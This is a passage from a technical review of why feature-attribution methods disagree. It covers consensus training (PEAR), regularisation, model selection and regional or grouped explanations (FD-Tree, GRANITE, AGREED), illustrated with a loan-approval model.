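PEAR uses two correlations because each can miss a conflict that the other detects. In the loan example, M1 and M2 have a Pearson correlation of 0.97 but a rank correlation of 0, so a loss with only the Pearson term would barely penalize them. With $\mu=0.75$, their combined agreement is only 0.24, so the penalty is much larger. Conversely, Schwarzschild and colleagues give an example of two attributions with a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of −0.83. The two attributions rank the features by magnitude in the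 same order but give them conflicting signs, and a loss with only the Spearman term would not penalize this.

Backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, needs a loss that changes smoothly, but the Spearman term depends on ranks, which change in jumps. A feature's rank stays the same while its score changes, until the score passes another feature's. PEAR therefore uses soft ranks, which are approximate positions that can take fractional values. Two features with nearly equal scores might have soft ranks of 1.4 and 1.6 instead of 1 and 2, and a small change in either score would shift both.

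The attribution methods in the loss must also be differentiable, which favours gradient methods. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. The first uses the gradient at the input being explained, and the second uses the average gradient along a path from a baseline to that input. The simplest way for a network to make the two attributions match is to keep the gradient constant along the path, as a linear model does.

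### How much agreement costs in accuracy

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested PEAR on Bank Marketing, California Housing and Electricity, three tabular datasets with two classes and six or seven features each. They used small networks with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. On California Housing with $\lambda=0.5$, pairwise rank agreement between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients rose from 87% to 96% on test data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not in the loss, rose from 56% to 79%. With seven features, the two methods therefore ordered about 17 of the 21 feature pairs the same way, up from 12, where chance would give half. They also report gains for other pairs of methods, including LIME and SHAP.

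These are the test accuracies in percent, with $\mu=0.75$:

| | Ordinary network | PEAR, λ = 0.5 | PEAR, λ = 0.75 | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 79.1 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 74.4 |
| California Housing | 84.9 | 83.2 | 82.5 | 81.5 |
| Electricity | 81.3 | 80.1 | 79.0 | 73.3 |

The linear model, a logistic regression, sets the lowest acceptable accuracy. If the retrained network did no better, the bank could use the regression and read its coefficients directly. With $\lambda=0.5$, PEAR barely reduced accuracy on Bank Marketing and reduced it by 1.2 points on Electricity. On California Housing, accuracy fell by 1.7 points, about half of the network's lead over the linear model. A bank whose model had a drop of that size would make 170 more wrong decisions per 10,000 applications.

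According to the paper, all the consensus-trained networks remained more accurate than the linear model, but in its table, accuracy on California Housing with $\lambda=0.5$ and only the Pearson term was 80.3%, more than a percentage point below the linear model's. The networks with $\lambda=0.5$ trained for 50 passes through the data and the ordinary ones for 30, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the new loss.

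A bank would also have to consider XGBoost, a popular library for gradient-boosted decision trees. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that XGBoost often combined high accuracy with strong agreement on tabular data without any consensus term. They found more agreement with PEAR in some cases, but treat the comparison as a side issue because they aimed to improve neural networks. They also acknowledge that most data scientists would be unlikely to choose a network like theirs for tabular data. PEAR is therefore most relevant to banks that already have a reason to use a neural network.

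### Whether the attributions remain informative

Two methods would agree perfectly if both gave every applicant the same meaningless scores. To check for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones with no predictive value. They then counted how often at least one random feature appeared in an attribution's top 5. Random rankings would include one more than 98% of the time. These are the percentages for three of the six methods, without and with consensus training:

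| | LIME | SHAP | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 30.4 → 25.1 | 17.1 → 12.0 | 43.1 → 0.1 |
| California Housing | 22.6 → 21.2 | 8.7 → 20.4 | 0.3 → 0.9 |
| Electricity | 11.8 → 9.1 | 16.0 → 9.5 | 6.8 → 3.1 |

Across all six methods and three datasets, the rate fell in 12 of 18 comparisons and rose in 5. All five increases were on California Housing, where the rate for SHAP more than doubled. The paper concludes that consensus training does not corrupt explanations. The results rule out a general collapse into meaningless scores, but the SHAP result on California Housing is evidence against that conclusion.

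The test also reveals little about the order of the real features. Seven real features can fill the top 5 in 2,520 different orders without a random one, so an attribution that wrongly put income above debt would pass. A random feature in the top 5 is also not always a mistake, because a network can accidentally learn to rely on noise, and a faithful attribution would then include it. SmoothGrad's large improvement on Bank Marketing could come from a network that ignores noise better, from more accurate scores, or from both.

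### Local linearity and what else may produce agreement

Schwarzschild and colleagues checked whether PEAR makes networks more linear. They took ten random planes through the input space, each passing through three real data points. On each plane they fitted a linear regression to the network's output and measured its mean absolute error. On the Electricity dataset, the error fell as $\lambda$ rose.

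They then used weight decay, which penalises large weights, to make networks more linear without PEAR. The error of the linear fit fell about as much as with PEAR, but agreement between attribution methods hardly improved. They concluded that linearity alone is not enough. A weakness of this comparison is that absolute error also falls when a network's outputs shrink, and weight decay tends to shrink them. The PEAR and weight-decay networks may therefore have differed in linearity more than the errors suggest. The strongest weight decay also reduced accuracy on Electricity to 76.9%, far below PEAR's.

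Still, the conclusion makes sense, because attribution methods can conflict even on the linear loan model. Suppose the model also subtracts 0.02 for each thousand of debt, and the applicant owes 10 thousand. The plain gradient ranks debt first (0.02 against 0.01 for income). Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero ranks income first (0.40 against 0.20 for debt), because it multiplies the average gradient by the feature's distance from the baseline.

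PEAR's experiments probably left out that multiplication. The paper describes Integrated Gradients as the average gradient along a path, and in the random-feature test it behaved almost exactly like the plain gradient. On California Housing, both methods included a random feature 0.0% of the time before consensus training and 1.4% after, compared with 24.8% and 25.9% for Gradient×Input, which does multiply. If the multiplication was left out, the loss compared two rates of change, which would agree fully in a linear model. SmoothGrad and LIME, the pair with the large gain on California Housing, also measure rates of change.

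The improvement between LIME and SHAP still needs explaining, since SHAP measures totals. Sarpong and Commey argue that it would be strange for the plain gradient and KernelSHAP to agree, because they compute different quantities. But a rate and a total will rank features in the same order if the network relies on some features much more than on others. If income had a slope of 0.019 and debt a slope of 0.001, the applicant's income would rank first by either measure. PEAR's Spearman term may encourage such gaps, because two features are less likely to swap ranks when their slopes are far apart. Weight decay has no such term, which would explain why it failed to raise agreement.

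Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their random-feature results support it only in part. If a network relied on fewer real features, the rest would score close to zero and random features would reach the top 5 more often. This happened on California Housing but not on the other two datasets. *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models* (2025) encourages a model to use fewer features by adding the entropy of the SHAP values to the loss. A second penalty discourages SHAP values that differ between similar inputs. Comparing the entropy of attributions before and after PEAR would show whether PEAR also concentrates them on fewer features.

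### Better attributions of a different model

Greater linearity can make attributions more faithful. An additive attribution gives each feature one score, and the sum of several features' scores should predict how the output changes when all of those features change. This prediction is exact for a linear model but poor for a network in which the effect of debt depends strongly on income, whichever method computes the scores. If consensus training removes such interactions, a list of scores will describe the retrained network better than any list could describe the original.

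But the improvement applies only to the retrained network. Suppose the old network added 0.01 to the approval score for each thousand of income up to 50 thousand, and nothing beyond that. For an applicant who earns 60 thousand, the plain gradient is 0, while the average gradient between zero income and 60 thousand is about 0.008. Both are correct, and an officer could learn from the difference that a higher income would no longer help this applicant. Consensus training might remove the conflict by giving income a constant slope of 0.008. The applicant's score would hardly change (0.48 from income instead of 0.50), but somebody earning 100 thousand would now get 0.80 instead of 0.50. If the old limit reflected how people repay loans, the new network's scores would be wrong more often, even though its attributions would agree more.

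A bank therefore cannot train a second network for agreement and use it to explain the first network's decisions, even if both networks approve the same people. Training can change a model's explanations without changing its predictions much. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares the SHAP attributions of models whose predictions agree, and traces the differences between them to the kind of model.

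### Agreement in language models

Training can also make attribution methods agree more without a loss term that rewards agreement. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, suspected that methods conflict on text because a network's representations of different words become too similar. The network turns each word into an embedding $e_t$, which represents the word alone, and then into a hidden state $h_t$, which also reflects its context. If all the hidden states represent the whole sentence, it is hard to trace a prediction back to particular words.

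They tested two penalties against this, conicity and tying. Other researchers had developed conicity, and Tutek and Šnajder had developed tying in earlier work, in both cases to make a network's attention weights more faithful. The formulas are

$$\text{conicity}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos(h_t,\bar h),\qquad \text{tying}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|h_t-e_t\|_2^2$$

$T$ is the number of words and $\bar h$ is the mean of the hidden states. Minimising conicity pushes the hidden states away from their mean, and minimising tying keeps each one close to its own word's embedding.

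The models were DistilBERT, a compact transformer, and an older recurrent network with attention. Each classified film reviews, shorter sentences by sentiment or subjectivity, and questions by type. Jukić and colleagues compared four attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, and a SHAP-based variant of each. The table shows the average Pearson correlation between pairs of methods for DistilBERT:

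| | Ordinary training | Conicity | Tying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Sentence sentiment | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Question type | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Film reviews | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Tying raised the correlation in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Conicity raised it in only five, although the paper reports a consistent improvement from both penalties. With tying, DistilBERT's F1 score, a measure of classification quality, changed by at most two points. The change was small partly because the researchers chose the strongest penalty that kept F1 within three points of the ordinary model's score on validation data.

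They prefer Pearson's correlation to rank correlation because tiny differences between unimportant words can reorder most of a ranking. In their example, two methods both give "great" by far the highest score in a seven-word sentence but rank the other six words in opposite orders. The Pearson correlation is 0.99, while Kendall's rank correlation is −0.43. With $\mu=0.75$, PEAR would give most of its weight to a rank correlation, the type of measure that shows less agreement here. Pearson's correlation is probably the better guide for an applicant who only needs to know the main reason.

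Jukić and colleagues compared easy texts, which the model classified correctly after each of five training passes, with ambiguous texts, which it got right only two or three times. Attribution methods agreed less on the easy texts. On the subjectivity data, the average correlation was 0.28 for easy texts and 0.48 for ambiguous ones, and the other three datasets showed the same pattern. This may be because an easy text contains many clues that would each be sufficient, so small changes barely affect the prediction and gradients carry little information. A loan applicant with a high income, no debt and no late payments would be similar, because no single fact is decisive. Conflict may therefore be milder for borderline applicants, who most need an explanation. Tying raised agreement for both groups but did not close the gap.

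Jukić and colleagues see the improvement as evidence that the same underlying problem reduces both agreement and faithfulness. They concede that treating agreement as a sign of faithfulness assumes that most methods are close to the truth, which they could not verify. Their four methods are also closely related, and in the recurrent network DeepLIFT and its SHAP variant gave perfectly correlated scores. Agreement among the four may be weak evidence about LIME, which the researchers left out because it took too long to compute.

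### Adversarial training and stable attributions

A bank that retrains its network every few months would want the reasons it gives to stay similar, even if different attribution methods still conflict. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, pursue this goal with adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered to increase its loss as much as possible. For an alteration $\delta$ of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel, the worst-case loss is approximately

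$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\approx\ell(x)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_1$$

A small alteration $\delta$ to an image changes the loss by $\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)$. The worst alteration moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, which increases the loss by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Training against such alterations therefore penalises large gradients and pushes many of them towards zero, so the plain-gradient map has fewer highlighted pixels. Gong and colleagues derive other penalties in the same way, including one that combines absolute and squared gradients.

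To test stability, they trained pairs of networks from different random starting points, after swapping 10% of the training images with test images. The plain-gradient maps of the two networks matched more closely after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Adversarial training also improved stability more than techniques that smooth or simplify the maps afterwards did.

The effect on accuracy depends on how strong the alterations are. On a set of photographs in ten classes, ordinary training gave 89.0% accuracy and a sparsity score of 46.5. A higher score means that fewer pixels share the total attribution. With weak alterations ($\epsilon=0.01$), sparsity rose to 56.7 and accuracy rose slightly, to 90.5%. With stronger ones ($\epsilon=0.10$), sparsity reached 65.5 but accuracy fell to 78.9%.

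Gong and colleagues measured the stability of one attribution method across networks, but did not measure agreement between methods. They leave an extension to Integrated Gradients to future work. Smaller gradients might bring the two methods closer together, but a small gradient can still vary a lot along the path from the baseline.

### Selecting a model that fits a desired ranking

Several models often fit the data about equally well but rely on different features. Together they form the Rashomon set, which a bank could search for a model with suitable explanations. *EXAGREE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a ranking of the features from a stakeholder, such as a loan officer or a regulator. It then searches the models whose loss is at most 5% above a reference model's for the one whose feature ranking is closest to the stakeholder's.

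They create candidate models by attaching an extra layer to the reference model and varying that layer's settings. For each candidate, they measure how much the loss rises when they replace a feature's values with random ones. This gives one importance score per feature for the whole dataset, not for a single applicant. A second network learns to predict these scores from the layer's settings, so that the search can follow gradients instead of testing every candidate. As in PEAR, soft sorting makes the ranking differentiable. Finally, they recompute the real importance scores of the selected models.

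If the importance of late payments never exceeds 0.10 in any good model and the importance of debt never falls below 0.20, no good model ranks late payments above debt. Li and colleagues use this to prove that a matching model does not always exist. The bank would learn from such a failure that the data do not support the officer's expectation.

The tests covered six datasets, including COMPAS and German Credit. They used the coefficients of a logistic regression in place of a stakeholder's ranking, and no actual stakeholders took part. The main reported gain in rank correlation with this ranking, up to 0.43, is measured against the average of four alternatives, one of which is a random ranking. Applying the same importance measure to the original network and the selected model gives a gain of between 0.01 and 0.19. On COMPAS, the correlation rose from 0.86 to 0.94, while a simple decision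 tree reached 0.95.

Li and colleagues also report gains in faithfulness, but they measure it by comparing the selected model's importance ranking with the coefficients of the original logistic regression. On COMPAS, that correlation rose from 0.86 to 0.98. The result shows that the ranking resembles the original model's coefficients, but it doesn't establish faithfulness, which requires comparing the ranking with the selected model's own behavior.

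EXAGREE also allows a separate model for each stakeholder. The officer and the regulator could then each receive a ranking they find convincing, but the bank can have used only one of the models to decide the application. If the bank uses the selected model, its explanation can at least be faithful, an advantage over choosing the most agreeable of several conflicting attributions.

Other researchers train models so that their attributions match human reasons. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) describes a loss that penalises attributions that differ from the words people marked as justifying a label. Gong and colleagues did something similar with records of where bird experts looked in photographs. The overlap between the experts' gaze and the top 5% of pixels rose from 33% to 51%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. PEAR is easier to use because it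 needs no such human data and only rewards agreement between two attribution methods. However, its loss does not prevent both methods from highlighting a feature that the model should not be using.

### Consistency and faithfulness in recent experiments

Training can also target other kinds of consistency. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) compares an added training term with a correction applied after training, both meant to make explanations from graph neural networks more consistent. The training term often scored better on explanation quality, but it required retraining or fine-tuning, and two of the models needed a further penalty to remain stable. A bank that cannot easily retrain a network in use might choose the correction instead.

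Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, studied whether consistency training improves faithfulness. Their network classified three types of brain tumour in MRI scans of 233 patients. They added a loss term that trained the network to produce Grad-CAM heatmaps that move with the image when it is cropped or flipped. After this training, the heatmap's highest point fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases, up from 27%, and the share of the heatmap's total score inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%.

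The faithfulness results were mixed:

| | Ordinary training | Consistency training | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Removal of image regions | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

The heatmaps therefore looked more sensible to a doctor without becoming consistently more faithful to the network. The differences are no larger than the variation between the five splits of the data, and they come from one dataset, one kind of network and one random seed. Akter and colleagues did not measure the consistency that the loss rewarded, so it is uncertain how well the training achieved its direct aim. Schwarzschild and colleagues did measure agreement in detail for PEAR, but they did not test how well the attributions predict the retrained network's response to altered inputs.

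## Tracing a conflict to its cause before reporting an explanation

When attribution methods conflict, a bank can find out why before it gives an applicant an explanation, without changing its model or attributions. People who average attributions, put rankings to a vote or retrain a model for agreement instead treat the conflict as a defect to remove.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) argue for this approach in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*. They object to averaging ranks, as AGREE does, and to reporting only the features that several methods rank at the top and give the same sign, because neither procedure involves examining what causes the conflict. Some conflict is normal, and can be informative, because different methods characterise a model in different ways.

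One example is a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from ten features, including whether the day is a working day. Permutation importance, which replaces a feature's values and measures how much the predictions change, ranked the working-day feature second. SHAP ranked it fourth. Partial dependence, which varies one feature and averages the predictions over the rest of the data, gave it no importance. Together, these results show that the feature affects predictions only in combination with other features, which a merged ranking would hide by placing it somewhere in the middle. The model predicts the most rentals at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so the kind of day mainly changes how the hour affects the prediction.

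Sarpong and Commey make a similar argument from mathematics, that choosing between attributions means choosing which mathematical properties the scores should have. They argue that stating those properties turns an unresolvable dispute into a modelling decision. Averaging still makes sense when the attributions are noisy estimates of one quantity, but a bank can't tell whether they are without looking for the cause of the conflict.

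### Matching the settings of two methods

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. It asks researchers to state the choices that define their scores, which fall into five kinds:

- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference, or baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input, for methods such as Integrated Gradients
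- the perturbation distribution, which defines the altered inputs that LIME and similar methods treat as nearby
- the conservation rule, which defines the quantity that methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation pass back through a network

The same choices can help trace a conflict. The bank checks that both methods explain the same output and score the same features, then matches the remaining choices one at a time to see when the conflict disappears.

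Suppose a loan model computes the log-odds of approval, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of approval to the probability of rejection. The model starts at −1.4, adds 0.06 for each thousand of income and subtracts 0.20 for each thousand of debt. An applicant earns 40 thousand (30 in salary and 10 from other sources) and owes 10 thousand. The average applicant earns 38 thousand and owes 5 thousand.

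One officer runs Integrated Gradients on the log-odds of approval, from a baseline of zero, with salary and other income as separate features. A colleague runs a version of KernelSHAP on the log-odds of *rejection*, with total income as one feature and replacement values that are consistent with the features present. In the bank's data, people who owe 10 thousand earn 42 thousand on average, and people who earn 40 thousand owe 5.4 thousand. These are the two sets of scores as the officers match their settings:

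| Matched so far | Integrated Gradients: income | Integrated Gradients: debt | KernelSHAP: income | KernelSHAP: debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 and 0.60 | −2.00 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Output | 1.80 and 0.60 | −2.00 | −0.04 | −0.84 |
| Feature units | 2.40 | −2.00 | −0.04 | −0.84 |
| Way of removing features | 2.40 | −2.00 | 0.12 | −1.00 |
| Baseline | 0.12 | −1.00 | 0.12 | −1.00 |

1. **Same output.** Explaining approval instead of rejection reverses the signs of the KernelSHAP scores. The methods now agree that debt hurt the application.
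2. **Same feature units.** Adding up the two income scores moves income ahead of debt in the Integrated Gradients ranking. Splitting a feature into several columns can push it down a ranking even if the model is unchanged.
3. **Same way of removing features.** Integrated Gradients changes income and debt without regard to how they go together in the data. When KernelSHAP does the same, its score for income changes from −0.04 to 0.12. The negative score arose because people with this much debt usually earn 42 thousand, so learning that this applicant earns only 40 thousand lowers the expected output. It did not mean that the model counts income against anyone.
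4. **Same baseline.** With the average applicant as the baseline for both methods, the scores are identical.
5. **Same precision.** With many features, KernelSHAP samples only some of the possible subsets, and Integrated Gradients approximates its integral with a limited number of steps. More samples and steps would reveal whether the remaining differences are numerical errors. This example has none left.

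Both original attributions were correct, but they compared the applicant with different baselines. With a baseline of zero, the applicant mostly learns that having an income helps. The average applicant is a more useful baseline for someone who wants to know why others got a loan.

The baseline can matter even more when features act together. Sarpong and Commey use the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Methods with identical settings can still give different scores, since even exact methods differ on some functions.

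### How interactions cause conflict

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. An attribution gives each feature only one score, so every method needs a rule for dividing the joint effect, and these rules differ between methods.

Suppose another version of the bank's model gives a score of 0.80 to someone with no debt, no late payments and an old account. Debt at the applicant's level lowers the score by 0.10, late payments lower it by 0.05, and a recently opened account lowers it by 0.12. Debt and late payments *together* lower it by a further 0.20. The applicant has all three problems and scores 0.33. Three methods can measure these effects exactly, from the same baseline, and still conflict:

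| | Debt | Late payments | New account | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change one feature from the baseline | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.27 |
| SHAP | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.47 |
| Reset one of the applicant's features | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.12 | −0.67 |

The first row leaves out the joint effect, SHAP splits it equally, and the last row counts it twice. As a result, the new account is the most important feature in the first row and the least important in the other two.

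Laberge and colleagues generalise this with a functional decomposition, which writes a model $h$ as a sum of parts:

$$h(x)=h_\emptyset+\sum_i h_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}h_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots=\sum_u h_u(x)$$

Each part $h_u$ depends only on the features in the set $u$. The parts with one feature are main effects, and those with two or more are interactions. If all three methods use the same reference data, their scores for feature $i$ on a single prediction are, up to a constant,

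$$\phi_i^{\mathrm{PD}}=h_i,\qquad \phi_i^{\mathrm{SHAP}}=\sum_{u\ni i}\frac{h_u}{|u|},\qquad \phi_i^{\mathrm{PI}}=\sum_{u\ni i}h_u$$

where PD is partial dependence and PI is permutation importance. Without interactions, each sum contains only $h_i$ and the scores are the same. A conflict between these three methods is therefore proof of an interaction.

This result does not cover every attribution method. The plain gradient, for example, can conflict with SHAP even in a linear model, where no features interact. This is a reason to match the settings before looking for interactions. Consensus training can remove interactions by making a network more linear, but Laberge and colleagues' remedy does not change the model.

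### Splitting the data into regions

A model with strong interactions overall may have weak ones within parts of the data. In the loan example, debt lowers the score by 0.30 for everyone with late payments and by 0.10 for everyone without. If the bank explains the two groups of applicants separately, all three methods give debt the same attribution within each group.

Laberge and colleagues find such regions with a decision tree that they call an FD-Tree:

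1. Take a sample of the data (they used 600 points). For every pair of points and every feature, copy that feature's value from one point to the other and record the prediction.
2. Try splitting the sample at different values of the features that interact most.
3. For each possible split, calculate how much conflict would remain in the two halves. One measure is the squared distance between the partial dependence and permutation importance scores. Another is the squared error left when the main effects alone stand in for the model.
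4. Keep the best split, then repeat the process in each half, up to a chosen depth. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight regions.
5. Recompute the explanations in each region, using only that region's data as the reference, and report them along with the tree.

They tested this on six tabular datasets, including credit defaults, incomes, house prices and bicycle rentals. On each dataset they trained five random forests and five gradient-boosted models, then fitted nine FD-Trees to every model, 540 in total.

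The benefit is hard to measure because SHAP and the other methods describe how a prediction differs from the average of the reference data. In a small region, predictions are usually close to that average, so the scores and the distances between them shrink. Even trees with random splits consistently reduced the measured conflict. Laberge and colleagues compared FD-Trees with these random trees and with ordinary regression trees fitted to the model's output, which minimise the size of the scores directly. The regression trees produced the smallest scores, but FD-Trees reduced conflict significantly more than either alternative, so smaller scores cannot explain the whole improvement.

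The regions can also show how a model treats different groups. On the income data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, every FD-Tree fitted to a random forest first separated married from unmarried people. Being young lowered the prediction for both groups, but more for married people. Being old lowered it for married people and raised it for unmarried people. An average over everyone would have hidden this difference, and a bank that found a similar pattern in a loan model would probably want its lawyers to review it.

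Most of the computation happens in the first step. With 600 points and ten features, it requires up to 3.6 million predictions, and doubling the sample would quadruple that number. Growing the tree is then fast because the explanations for every possible region are averages of the stored predictions. The drawback of a small sample is that a different one could produce different regions.

### Conflict caused by correlated features

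Regions can reduce conflicts caused by correlations between features as well as those caused by interactions. In the first loan example, the score for income changed sign when KernelSHAP accounted for the correlation between income and debt. *GRANITE* (2026) extends regional explanations to conflicts of this kind. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues prove that if two methods remove features in the same way, any difference between their scores comes from interactions. If the methods differ only in whether the replacement values preserve the correlations between features, the difference comes from those correlations.

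Their example is the model $3X_1X_2+X_3+2X_4$, where $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each either 1 or −1 and $X_4$ tends to be higher when $X_3$ is 1. Over all the data, the effect of $X_1$ alone averages to zero, but $X_1$ contributes $3x_1x_2$ to each prediction. Splitting the data on $X_2$ removes this conflict because the effect is $3x_1$ in one region and $-3x_1$ in the other. For $X_4$, a method that ignores correlations gives $2x_4$, while one that respects them adds the expected value of $X_3$ given $x_4$. Splitting on $X_3$ fixes its value within each region, so the two methods agree about $X_4$.

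GRANITE, the procedure, also grows a tree:

1. Choose the two explanations that should agree. They can differ in how they treat interactions or in how they treat correlations.
2. Compute the predictions needed for both explanations on a sample of the data.
3. Split the data where this most reduces the remaining difference, and repeat up to a chosen depth. Each region must contain a minimum number of points.
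4. Undo splits that reduce the difference too little to justify another region.

Herbinger and colleagues measured the effect on the bicycle data, with regions learned on training data and conflict measured on test data. The table shows the conflict that remained in a gradient-boosted model, as a percentage of the conflict without any splits:

| Cause of conflict and type of explanation | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
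|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions, individual predictions | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Interactions, overall importance | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| Correlations, individual predictions | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Correlations, overall importance | 26% | 6% | 3% |

With a neural network and a random forest, between 2% and 16% of the conflict remained at the greatest depth. These reductions are large, but the percentages don't distinguish real agreement from smaller scores. Random splits would presumably have achieved part of the reduction, as they did for Laberge and colleagues. The figures also come from a single dataset, where one yes-or-no feature, working day, explains much of the conflict. Herbinger and colleagues say that GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly like this. When an effect changes gradually, reducing the conflict may take many regions.

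Users can limit the number of regions by accepting some interactions. On the bicycle data, Herbinger and colleagues set GRANITE to ignore interactions between two features and reduce only those among three or more. It then split only on working day. The reader gets two regions, each with a chart of how hour and temperature act together, instead of a longer list of regions with one score per feature.

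GRANITE requires a similar amount of computation to an FD-Tree. With 1,000 points and ten features, it needs about 10 million predictions when replacement values are chosen without accounting for correlations between features. Memory use grows with the square of the number of points, and each extra level of the tree can double the search.

### Grouping features that interact

The bank can also keep all applicants together and give interacting features a single attribution as a group, as *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* (Laberge and Ahmad, 2026) does. In the loan example, debt and late payments together lower the score by 0.35, and the new account lowers it by 0.12. All three methods give these two numbers because the joint effect of 0.20 now falls within one group.

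Their main result concerns conflicts between faithfulness measures. The loan example shows how interactions cause these conflicts. Resetting only the debt raises the output by 0.30, as the last row of the earlier table predicts, while SHAP predicts 0.20. Resetting both debt and late payments raises it by 0.35, as SHAP predicts, while the last row predicts 0.55. A test that resets one feature at a time would therefore favour the last row, and a test that resets these two together would favour SHAP.

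Laberge and Ahmad prove that this conflict disappears when there are no interactions between groups. The argument is short for measures such as infidelity, which compare predicted and observed changes. Without such interactions, the model is a sum with one term per group $G$:

$$f(x)=c+\sum_G g_G(x_G)$$

Give each group the score $\phi_G=g_G(x_G)-g_G(x'_G)$, where $x'$ is the baseline. If we then reset any collection $\mathcal S$ of groups to the baseline, the output changes by

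$$f(x)-f(x_{[\mathcal S\to x']})=\sum_{G\in\mathcal S}\phi_G$$

The scores predict exactly this change, so infidelity is zero whichever groups the test resets and however often it resets them. Any other score for a group would give the wrong prediction when the test resets only that group. There is therefore a single best explanation, and the bank can find it without choosing a faithfulness measure.

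The guarantee covers only tests that reset whole groups to the same baseline. It doesn't cover a test that resets the debt but leaves the late payments, because the group's score applies only to resetting both together. An applicant can pay off a debt but cannot undo a late payment, so the score of −0.35, though correct, doesn't show how much paying off the debt would help.

An unofficial summary on the website Papernotes describes the grouping procedure, which has the name AGREED:

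1. Start with every feature in its own group. For images, start with small square patches.
2. For each group, calculate the squared difference between its effect when changed alone from the baseline and its effect when reset from the actual input.
3. Take the group with the largest difference and merge it with the group with which it interacts most strongly. In images, only neighbouring patches may merge.
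4. Repeat until the remaining conflict falls below a threshold or the desired number of groups remains.

According to Papernotes, Laberge and Ahmad tested AGREED on marketing data and on photographs with three image classifiers. On the marketing data, conflict between methods fell as groups merged, including between pairs the procedure did not target, such as partial dependence and SHAP. The measures of unfaithfulness also moved towards zero. On the photographs, AGREED's patches gave less conflict and lower infidelity than a fixed grid or a standard segmentation method with patches of the same average size. The summary gives no percentages, so the reduction in conflict cannot be compared with GRANITE's. For tabular data, the computation required grows with the square of both the number of features and the number of data points. For images, the search has to start again for each photograph.

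Some models make the search unnecessary. *Neural additive models* sum the outputs of small networks that each take only a few features as input, so their structure shows which features can interact. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) links any two features that enter the same network and groups all features connected by a chain of links, so features in different groups do not interact. But chains can make these groups very large. If income interacts with debt, debt with late payments, and late payments with account age, all four features end up in one group.

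### The price of agreement

Regional and grouped explanations make the methods agree without averaging their scores. In the loan example, resetting the debt changes the output by 0.30 for an applicant with late payments and by 0.10 for one without. The average of the three scores for debt, −0.20, matches neither change. A regional explanation reports both changes, each with the group of applicants it applies to. A grouped explanation scores debt and late payments together. In both cases the methods agree because the result no longer depends on how they divide a joint effect.

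The applicant may not have asked the narrower question. Everyone in the region's reference data has late payments, so every method gives late payments a score of zero. An applicant who saw only the regional scores would learn about the debt and the new account but not about the late payments, even though they contributed to the rejection. The bank therefore has to report the region as part of the explanation, and perhaps explain how being in that region counts against the applicant.

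Perfect agreement is also easy to reach in useless ways. If a region contains only one applicant, the reference data are identical to the applicant and every method gives every feature a score of zero. If one group contains all the features, its score is the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline, with an infidelity of zero. So the bank cannot use agreement alone to decide when to stop splitting or merging. Someone has to decide how much conflict to accept in return for a readable explanation.

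That trade-off is worst for models in which most features interact. Papernotes reports that grouping worked better on models with mostly two-feature interactions than on boosted trees with interactions among many features, where merging a few features may not be enough. Large groups are also hard to interpret. Laberge and Ahmad ask in their slides, "How do we interpret the contribution of a group???" Charts can show the joint effect of two features, but the joint effect of five is about as hard to understand as the original model.

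Regions have similar problems. Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that readers must understand both the regions and the model's behaviour in each. With eight regions, a bank would have eight feature rankings instead of one. The explanation can also jump at a border between regions even where the model changes smoothly, so two applicants with almost identical records could receive different reasons.

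Laberge and colleagues also concede that their method assumes more agreement is better, although other researchers have used conflict between explanations to detect irregularities in models and data. They suggest showing partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance side by side for the whole dataset to users who find regions too complicated. The methods will still conflict, but readers can treat a large gap between them as a warning that a feature's effect depends on other features.

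## When agreement between methods counts as evidence

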